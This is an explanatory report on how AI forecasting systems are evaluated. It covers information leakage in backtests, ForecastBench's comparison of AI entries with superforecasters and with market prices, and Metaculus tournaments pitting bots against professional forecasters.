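Most of the evidence that training improves forecasts comes from backtests, in which a system forecasts events whose outcomes its developers already know, using only information from before those outcomes. Developers rely on backtests because they are fast. A question asked in October may not resolve until December, so testing one change on live questions can take months. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) backtested AI agents on 1,417 questions. A typical agent took five or six minutes per question, and the most accurate one cost $0.55 per question. At those rates, ten copies running at once could finish all the questions in about 14 hours for under $800.

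Testing a system on past events risks leakage, meaning that information about the outcomes reaches the system. A developer may then think the system forecast an answer that it only looked up.

### How a backtest works

The developer picks a past date and tries to put the system in the position of someone forecasting on that date:

1. Choose a model whose training data ends before the events.
2. Limit its searches to material from before the chosen date, using a search engine's date filter or an archive of saved pages.
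3. Ask questions that people wrote before the outcome, or could have written then.
4. Score the forecasts against the outcomes.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found problems with each of the first three steps. They argue that nobody can trust a published score if the system could have found the answers without forecasting them, though they don't prove that any particular score is too high.

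Developers are also running out of usable events, because AI companies now release models sooner after their training data ends. If the data ends in June and the model comes out in September, a developer testing it on release has only three months of events, which is too short a period to test any forecast made a year ahead.

### Outcomes in the training data

AI companies publish the date when a model's training data ends to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing later. GPT-4o's published cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that it was November, the model correctly said that Presidents Biden and Xi had met on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. Companies can also add later facts to the standing instructions they give a model. Anthropic's instructions reportedly told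 a model with data up to November 2024 about Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

A safer rule is to leave a gap of a few months, or to use only events that happened after the model's release. But both shorten the already short period available for testing.

Developers could test a model on years of past events if it could set aside what it knows about them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. The set included 201 questions that resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models and 276 that resolved after the latest. The models' average Brier score was about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones (lower is better). Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the earlier questions were not much easier.

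Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. The remaining gap was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics questions. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress with an instruction.

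They also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions too recent to be in either model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. DeepSeek may have learned the outcomes themselves or only the news leading up to them, but either would make a backtest unreliable.

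Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably expose leaked answers. An automated check found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the written reasoning, yet the models kept their advantage. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It reasoned that such ceasefires are rare and suggested a starting rate of 10–20%. This doesn't show whether the model had good reasons for going lower or remembered that the war continued.

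### Outcomes in the search results

A model that doesn't know an outcome may still find it online. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. An AI model checked the 38,879 pages that came back and found later information in a third of them. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a strong clue to the outcome, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer outright. The figures for the search engine DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

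One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's results included a 2017 missile database that its editors had kept updating until 2023, and a 2016 article whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023. On a question about NATO, one page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023, so checking the page's date would not have caught the leak. Missing information can also give away an answer. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and includes no war, it shows that there was no war by 2024.

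The researchers then measured how much the leaks helped a model forecast 93 questions from 2025:

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong clues or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |

The clean pages barely helped, so almost all of the improvement came from leaks. But this is close to a worst case, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which at least one page contained the answer, and they gave the model the leaky pages alone rather than mixed in with dozens of others.

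The order of search results can also leak answers, because a search engine ranks old pages using what people later found important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Wuhan is a very large city, and few people outside it had heard of the institute before COVID-19. Removing pages that mention later events would not fix this, because the pages can predate those events.

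Removing pages can also make the test too easy. If an article pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, a filter would remove the corrected article. The system would then never see the misleading version that forecasters had at the time.

### Questions that give away the answer

Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the answer immediately. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040.

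Backtests can also leak answers when developers keep every question that has already resolved, including those whose deadlines haven't passed. One set of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could only have resolved that early if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another. Developers can avoid it by keeping a question only if they could already have confirmed any of its possible answers, which usually means waiting until its deadline has passed.

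Questions written from news reports can reveal the answer by being oddly specific. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question is strong evidence that it happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from the same collection and gave it no news. It got up to 80% of the four-option multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it got only 55% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

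A set of questions written from news reports also leaves out some that people would have asked. In 2024, a forecaster might reasonably have estimated a company's revenue for autumn 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, newspapers would soon stop writing about it, and a program that writes questions from the news would probably never produce one about that revenue.

### The claim of superhuman forecasting in 2024

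In September 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine, which used GPT-4o with a written prompt and a news search (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*). They tested it on 177 Metaculus events from after October 2023, when they believed GPT-4o's training data ended. Its forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 87.7% of the events, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd, a difference within the margin of error.

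After its forecasts were corrected by Platt scaling, the bot had a Brier score of 0.0934, better than the crowd's 0.0952. Without the correction, it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* asks whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been corrected in the same way. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and disclosed the conflict of interest, but the objection doesn't depend on FutureSearch's credibility.

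Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier AI forecaster, ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The results appear in the LessWrong discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, where lower is better. Both did worse than in the original test, so the new questions were probably harder, but the crowd now led by a wide margin. One of the Metaculus questions was about Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, and Halawi found that GPT-4o had this information.

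These checks don't show how much leakage helped the bot in the original test. But Halawi's test also used past events, so any leaks would have helped the bot there too, and it still clearly lost.

### The AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters

Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, which combines the forecasts of ten AI agents, has a stronger claim. Alur and colleagues compared it with superforecasters and with market prices:

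| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 498 from ForecastBench | 0.1076 | Superforecasters: 0.1110 |
| 602 from a later version of that set | 0.1099 | Superforecasters: 0.1152 |
| 1,610 from busy prediction markets | 0.1258 | Market price: 0.1106 |
| 64 on live markets | 0.1002 | Market price: 0.1111 |

On the 498 questions, the lead over the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so Alur and colleagues call the two "statistically indistinguishable". This does not show that they are equally good, because the test could have missed a real difference in either direction.

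They were more careful about the correction than Phan and colleagues, because they also applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts. The AIA Forecaster still led at the scaling strength that suited the superforecasters best.

They also checked 502 search results by hand for leaks and estimated that 1.65% of all results contained later information. An AI judge then flagged suspicious results throughout the test. In a version of the system without its final adjustments, removing every flagged result changed the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every heavily flagged question changed it to 0.1166. Both changes are much smaller than the lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters. But the judge missed 9 of the 25 leaks in the hand-checked sample, and neither calculation removes the leaks it missed.

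A low leak rate with one model doesn't guarantee a low rate with another, because each model writes its own searches. When Alur and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in their system, the system scored 0.1076 on the 1,610 market questions, apparently beating the market. They called the result a "mirage" after finding that 17% of the model's searches had returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

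The 64 live questions rule out leakage, but they are too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's, and no superforecasters answered them. The AIA Forecaster's results therefore make it plausible, but don't establish, that an AI system had matched superforecasters by late 2025.

### Filters, archives and replayed news

Murphy uses four defences against leaked answers in backtests of the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. The search engine filters results by date, and a language model then removes any that seem to contain later information. The system's data tools only return data up to the forecast date, and the system can't open the pages that would settle the question. A second model audited the search results that got through and flagged 1.5% of them.

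Even at that rate, leaks can affect many questions. If a system receives 50 results for each question and 1.5% of results leak at random, about 53% of questions will have at least one leak. In practice, leaks probably cluster on certain questions, and many reveal nothing useful. Developers should still report the number of affected questions as well as the number of leaked results.

A frozen archive keeps later edits to web pages out of the test. Liptay and colleagues at FutureSearch used questions asked in October 2025 and saved about 10,100 web pages for each. Their agents can search only these pages, so anyone with the archive can repeat the test under the same conditions. But El Lahib and colleagues point out that FutureSearch's archive tool orders the saved pages by live Google rankings, so later events may still affect which pages an agent sees first.

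An archive also can't keep the outcomes out of a newer model's training data. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, seemed to use information from after the questions were asked. Developers therefore have to keep building new archives as new models come out.

Forecast-Dojo, the environment in which Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet, replays the news in date order, so the system forecasts the same event again as more articles become available. FutureSim also replays the news this way. Replaying the news can test how well a system revises its forecasts, which a test on a single date can't do. Ye and colleagues used only events from after their starting model's release, so that its training data wouldn't include the outcomes. The drawback of replaying the news is that an archive covers much less than the open web.

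### What a backtest can still show

Backtests are most useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same questions. Murphy found that 62% of the variation in scores came from the difficulty of the questions, so giving both versions the same questions removes much of the noise. With 1,417 questions, Liptay and colleagues could detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004.

Testing the same models with and without search can also show why one did better. When the agents did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143 (lower is better). When both received the same research summaries and could not search, Opus scored 0.153 and Gemini 0.141. Opus's lead as an agent therefore seems to have come from finding better evidence rather than judging it better. Such comparisons are fair only if both versions of a system are equally exposed to leaks. A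 version that searches more often has more chances to find the answer, so some of its improvement may come from leakage.

Leaks usually help a system, so a poor backtest result is generally more trustworthy than a good one. For example, the AIA Forecaster's loss to market prices on the 1,610 questions is more convincing than its narrow lead over the superforecasters. But a poor result can understate a system's skill if strict date filters removed evidence that the system should have had.

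A backtest with no leaks still covers only one version of history. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coin tosses. A hidden fair coin first decides whether every later toss has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. A forecaster who doesn't know which should say 50% each time, for an average logarithmic score of −0.69 (higher is better). A second forecaster who always says two-thirds scores −0.64 if the later tosses favour heads and −0.87 if they don't, an average of about −0.75. The second forecaster is worse on average but still has an even chance of beating the first in any long test.

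The result of a presidential election can affect hundreds of later questions about policy, so a system that happened to assume the right winner would look better than one that gave honest odds. Adding more questions from the same months would not correct this. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing systems over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that one lucky assumption can't determine every result.

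## ForecastBench and the comparison with superforecasters

A backtest can leak answers because the outcomes already exist. ForecastBench avoids this by asking about events that haven't happened yet, and it releases new questions every two weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, also has scores for superforecasters, so the benchmark has become the main evidence on whether AI has caught up with them. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that some systems probably had caught up. It based this claim on human forecasts from 2024 and AI forecasts on different questions.

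### How a round works

Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes by filling in templates from public data on conflicts, economies, share prices and Wikipedia records. One example from Bastani and colleagues is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a 30-day period than its average over the previous year. The other 250 are "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people have already made forecasts. One is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The "market price" is the platform's current probability, even on platforms where nobody trades.

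The program picks the questions and records the market prices ten days before forecasts are due. AI teams see the list only in the last 24 hours before the deadline, which Karger and colleagues say gives the teams less time to game the test. They submit one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. The first round was in July 2024, so no dataset forecast for three years or more has come due, and the dataset scores so far cover forecasts of a year at most.

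Claims about superforecasters usually refer to the tournament leaderboard, where entrants may use any tools and receive the recorded market price. This leaderboard gives the dataset and market scores equal weight. A new entrant appears after 50 days, once enough questions have resolved to make its score fairly stable. A preliminary leaderboard shows results after about ten days, but only for dataset questions. The institute also keeps a baseline leaderboard for models without tools or market prices, but plans to retire it.

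### The human forecasts

The human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each 20 questions, drawn at random from a set of 200. About halfway through, the superforecasters could read each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss them and answer further questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and eight on average. The researchers also recruited 500 members of the public, who answered 20 questions each in an hour-long survey.

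This was the only time people and AI models answered the same ForecastBench questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better. The public's median scored 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. The best model without access to market prices scored 0.136.

A reader of the post by Bastani and colleagues objected that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of several superforecasters. The objection applies less to the systems now at the top of the leaderboard, because several of them also combine many forecasts.

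### Comparing scores on different questions

ForecastBench has to estimate how hard each question was, because the latest AI systems and the superforecasters have no questions in common. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model in which each score is the sum of two numbers and some noise:

score = forecaster's average error + question's difficulty + noise

Suppose an older AI model scores 0.15 on one round and 0.18 on a later one. If the model hasn't changed, the later questions were probably harder by about 0.03. A new system's score of 0.14 on the later round would then be equivalent to 0.11 on the earlier one.

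But an older model may do worse on the later round because its knowledge is out of date. ForecastBench would then overestimate the difficulty of the later questions and give new systems too much credit. To limit this, it uses a model to estimate difficulty only up to a year after the model's training data ends. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 therefore depends on a chain of models, and errors can build up along it.

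For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, the measure of difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. In Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analyst reconstructs the calculation from ForecastBench's published code and data. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830, and the market's was 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference:

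0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

A negative score means that they beat the market. ForecastBench then adds the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769:

−0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596

Finally, it converts the result to the Brier Index, on which higher is better:

(1 − √0.0596) × 100 ≈ 75.6

This method assumes that beating the market by a given amount takes the same skill in every round. If the platforms' prices became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, a new system would need more skill than the superforecasters needed to earn the same adjusted score.

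A score of 70.6 on the index is what a forecaster would get by giving a 70.6% chance to everything that happens and a 29.4% chance to everything that doesn't. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, warn that it doesn't mean 70.6% of the forecasts were right. They also called the index strictly proper, which the Forecasting Research Institute later admitted was a mistake. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the distance in percentage points between forecast and outcome, which rewards rounding forecasts to 0% or 100%. This doesn't affect the order of the leaderboard, because ForecastBench averages the squared errors before converting them to the index.

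The index also moves when nobody's forecasts have changed. The superforecasters' market index was 80.3 in April 2026 and 75.6 in August, although their adjusted score was −0.0173 in both months. The market's average error on the pool had risen by about 37%, which lowered everyone's index.

This makes percentage comparisons unreliable too, so it is safer to quote the difference in Brier scores. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, converts the April market scores back to Brier scores of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, and concludes that the AI system's error was about 50% larger. With the pool average from August, the same difference of 0.02 would make the error only about a third larger.

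### From a clear gap to likely parity

The table shows how the comparison has changed. Scores can be compared only within a row, because ForecastBench has changed its scoring method and question pool.

| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Brier score, same questions (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| October 2025 | Adjusted Brier score (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.101 |
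| March 2026 | Brier Index (higher is better) | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| September 2026 | Brier Index (higher is better) | 68.9 | 68.8 |

The September scores come from a newspaper column, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), which also gives 62.8 for the public and just over 61 for models without special tuning. The shrinking scale explains little of the change since March. Between April and August, it reduced an otherwise unchanged gap on market questions from 4.0 points to 3.3, whereas the overall gap between superforecasters and the best AI system fell from 2.7 points to 0.1.

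The institute opened the tournament to outside teams in October 2025. Until then, the best AI entries were its own runs of general models with simple prompts. By January 2026, systems from xAI and the startup Cassi shared second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters on the adjusted Brier score. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe both systems in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The xAI team gave an early version of Grok 4.20 search tools and a programming environment, had it forecast each question eight times and averaged the results. Cassi's system broke each question into smaller ones, searched for recent news and collected forecasts from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Another model then produced a final probability based on their reasoning.

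In the July announcement, the institute reported that Cassi's updated system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's had a p-value of 0.14.

Like the AIA Forecaster's backtest, these results don't establish that the systems are as skilled as superforecasters. Cassi's result is consistent with equal skill. The p-values for xAI and DeepMind suggest that their systems are less skilled, but the benchmark is too noisy to confirm this.

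Cassi's system was also the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considered this significant because those questions often require judgment about unusual events, whereas AI systems have an advantage on dataset questions, which involve looking up figures and calculating base rates. But in August the lead was only 0.0047, with Cassi's adjusted market score at −0.0220 and the superforecasters' at −0.0173. That difference could easily be luck, because the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' score alone ran from −0.0354 to −0.0016.

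On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in July, led by three from a company called Torchcast. Such leads can disappear as more questions resolve. Good Judgment points out that four DeepMind entries were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but only one remained above them by April. A lead held by 17 entries is harder to dismiss as luck, though some come from the same team and probably make similar errors.

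The institute attached several caveats to its announcement. It had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, and the statistical method linking current results to that year grows less reliable over time. Rankings may shift as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. In November, Alexander cited the announcement without these caveats as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

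### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. It replied to the announcement within about a week with *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. The institute accepts that the comparison is getting weaker. But the age of the human forecasts would bias the result only if superforecasters had become more accurate since 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves, or if the difficulty adjustment was wrong. Neither is implausible, and a new round with people and machines answering the same questions would largely settle the dispute.

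The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values. It does not appear to have published results from that round by early December.

Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 exercise didn't let superforecasters work as they normally do. It says they forecast largely alone, with little updating, which is only partly right because they spent about half of the nine days in a group stage. But that stage offered only a few days of optional discussion among about eight people, whereas Good Judgment's smallest client projects usually have at least 16 superforecasters per question, critics who challenge the forecast, and updates as news arrives. The Good Judgment Project's experiments showed that teamwork improves accuracy, so a full team would probably have set a higher standard than the quick group forecast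 used in ForecastBench.

The questions may also favour AI. Developers can study ForecastBench's templates and data sources in advance and tune their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters in 2024 saw them for the first time. The institute planned to change the dataset questions, which would reduce this advantage for a while.

Good Judgment adds that many market questions don't require much political judgment either. Two of the institute's own examples are whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Such questions make the comparison less informative about the unfamiliar political risks that Good Judgment's clients ask about, but they don't make it invalid, because people can look up sports and climate records too. The company says AI models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, but it describes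 the sample as small and gives no scores.

According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster pointed out in a survey that developers enter many systems every two weeks, so one system would eventually beat the human score by chance. By August 2026 there were more than 500 entries, compared with one attempt by the superforecasters.

Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's reports that its professional forecasters had beaten bots "by a large margin". That evidence is out of date, since *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between the professionals and the bots.

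### How much comes from the market price

An entrant can do well on market questions by repeating the market price given in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5, then the best AI model on the tournament leaderboard, was roughly copying that price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, and 26 of the 122 matched exactly. Newer models that relied less on the price ranked below it.

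Using the market price is fair because the superforecasters had it as well. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Cassi also uses it openly. When its system's forecast differs a lot from the market price, another model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the adjusted Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the gap then remaining between Cassi and the superforecasters.

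What matters is how much an entrant adds to the price, and ForecastBench's leaderboard doesn't show this directly. Dominus worked out the score of a forecaster who adds nothing. Someone who submitted the market price from the due date would have an adjusted score of zero by definition. But the price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Copying the older price would therefore give an adjusted score of about 0.0076, and an index of

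(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 ≈ 70.93

The table compares this with other market scores in August 2026. The last two rows are medians for models the institute ran itself, once with the price in the prompt and once without.

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price from the due date | 72.3 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
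| Institute's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |

The institute's models did little better than answering 50% every time when they weren't given the price, and even when they were, they did worse than they would have by copying it. These models couldn't search for news, so their scores probably understate what a full forecasting system could do without the price. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the tournament leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the price in the prompt.

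Dominus also tested whether each of 527 entries differed significantly from the market, using the market's price on the due date. No entrant received that price in its prompt, though a system that could search might have found it. The tests found that 442 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests that limited the expected share of false positives to 5%.

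Two entries, Cassi's (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' (p = 0.017), beat the market when tested individually. Dominus argues that readers can take these results at face value because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, whose reputation predates ForecastBench. The institute singled out Cassi after seeing its leaderboard scores, which luck could have improved. Dominus estimates that about two entries would pass such a test by chance even if none had a real advantage.

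The market is hard to beat partly because its price is often already close to certainty. On half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Entrants did best relative to the market where the price was closer to 50%. The superforecasters could have benefited from answering more of those uncertain questions, but their lead over the market barely changed when Dominus adjusted for the mix of questions.

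*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) also found that the information leading general models added to the market price stayed close to zero across 25 ForecastBench rounds and didn't increase with model size. Superforecasters added far more, though only one round has human data.

A system can be less accurate than the market and still be useful. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster did worse than the market price in a backtest on busy prediction markets, but Alur and colleagues found that combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone. A system that copied the price couldn't produce this gain, though leaked answers may have contributed to it. ForecastBench could run the same check on live questions by reporting how much more accurate the market price becomes when averaged with each entry's forecasts.

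### The test on interest rates

The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with a market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary of the July 2026 article, the comparison was a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls to keep later information out. The AI system did about as well as the market but no better.

Its written reasoning suggests why. Before the Federal Reserve's April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it used prices from Polymarket and a tool that converts futures prices into probabilities. A forecaster who starts from market prices and rarely moves far from them will get about the same score as the market.

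Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites the newspaper's finding that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets on these decisions in 2024 and 2025. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI system's was at times below 90%.

That example shows confidence that proved right once, which is weak evidence. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so the AI system's test covered only about 14. Good Judgment also cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung sharply towards an end to rate rises and the superforecasters correctly held steady. It concludes that an AI system anchored to market trackers cannot avoid such overreactions. This is true of a system that copies the market, but a developer could build one that gives less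 weight to sudden price changes. Cassi's score on ForecastBench is some evidence, though not conclusive, that an AI system can start from market prices and improve on them.

### Prophet Arena and FutureX

Two other live benchmarks measure different things. Prophet Arena takes events from prediction markets and gives every model the same news and market data, so it tests how well models weigh evidence rather than find it. Besides the Brier score, it calculates the return from betting on a model's forecasts at market prices. A model that copied the market price would have no reason to bet, so this measure shows more directly than ForecastBench's index whether a model adds anything to that price.

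FutureX tests AI agents that have to find the evidence themselves. It gathers new questions from many websites, and some require a name, a number or a list instead of a probability. A good score therefore depends on research and correct answers, and is weaker evidence of calibration. Neither benchmark has a superforecaster score to compare with ForecastBench's.

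## Tournaments of bots against professional forecasters

ForecastBench compares current AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Metaculus avoids this mismatch in timing by asking people and bots the same questions in the same week. It began its tournament series in the third quarter of 2024 and renamed it FutureEval in February 2026. The bots compete against ten paid Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their accuracy on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The Pros beat the best bots easily in the first half of 2025, but in spring and summer 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

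### How a season works

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Metaculus released a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after 90 minutes, so makers could improve their bots between questions but could hardly supervise every forecast.

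The Pros answered 99 of these questions, which Metaculus drew at random from each week's list. They had three days for each question, and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes, so they always worked from the latest news, but they couldn't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed. The Pros could use AI tools in their research, so the tournament doesn't compare the bots with unaided humans.

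Metaculus ranked the bots on the 198 scored questions that the Pros did not answer and put the top ten on the bot team. Ranking them on the questions both groups answered would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions and biased the comparison in the bots' favour. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The spring team combined bots from Mantic and Preseen with several hobbyists' entries, so no single company offers the forecaster that came so close to the Pros.

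### The head-to-head score

Metaculus compares the two teams with a form of the logarithmic score:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 70%. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) = −15.4, and the Pros win the question. If it doesn't happen, the score is 100 × ln(0.4/0.3) = +28.8, and the bots win.

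If the Pros' 70% is exactly right, the bots will lose about 2 points on average on such questions. But each question will produce either a loss of 15 or a gain of 29, so it takes many questions to detect even a fairly large difference in accuracy.

Metaculus ranks individuals by peer score, the average of a forecaster's head-to-head scores against everyone else. Suppose three people forecast 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. Their peer scores are −22.1, +1.0 and +21.1, which add up to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. A peer score depends on how good the other forecasters are, so 20 points against weak bots is less impressive than 20 points against Pros.

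### The record since 2024

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score per question. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
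| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The Pros clearly won three of the first four comparisons. In spring 2026 they led by 1.25 points, but the interval runs from a Pro lead of nearly 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. If the teams were equally accurate, chance alone would give the Pros a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time.

Wilson published the summer result on 1 December 2026. The p-value was 0.935, which is not the probability that the teams are equally accurate. It implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in the spring. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise, and the change between seasons was not significant (p = 0.784).

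To show that the teams are equal for practical purposes, someone would first have to set the largest gap that doesn't matter, and the whole confidence interval would have to fall within that limit. If the limit were 5 points, which is the difference between forecasting 66.6% and 70% for an event that happens, the spring result would just pass and the summer result would fail. Judging by how much the spring scores varied, measuring the gap to within one point either way would take about 1,300 shared questions, and Metaculus had 99.

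The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots nearly caught up because many of the bots' wins were larger. This can happen when one side is more confident. If the Pros forecast 97% and the bots forecast 94%, the Pros gain about 3 points on the bots when the event happens and lose 69 when it doesn't. So winning most of the questions is weak evidence that the Pros are more accurate.

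There is much better evidence that the bots improved between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, because the two intervals are far apart. The mix of questions changed too, but that explains little of the difference:

| Type of question | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −9.8 | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −37.5 | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −8.7 | −23.2 | 3.47 |

If the Q2 2025 questions had come in the same proportions as the spring ones, the bots' score would have been about −18.7 instead of −20.03. The new question types matter more for the apparent decline at the start of 2025. Metaculus asked only yes-or-no questions in 2024, and on questions of that type the bots did about as well in Q1 2025 as in the previous quarter.

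The bots' forecasts also seem to have moved closer to the Pros' on individual questions. The spring interval is less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, although the number of questions was similar (99 and 93). The interval could only shrink that much if the two teams' scores usually differed less on each question.

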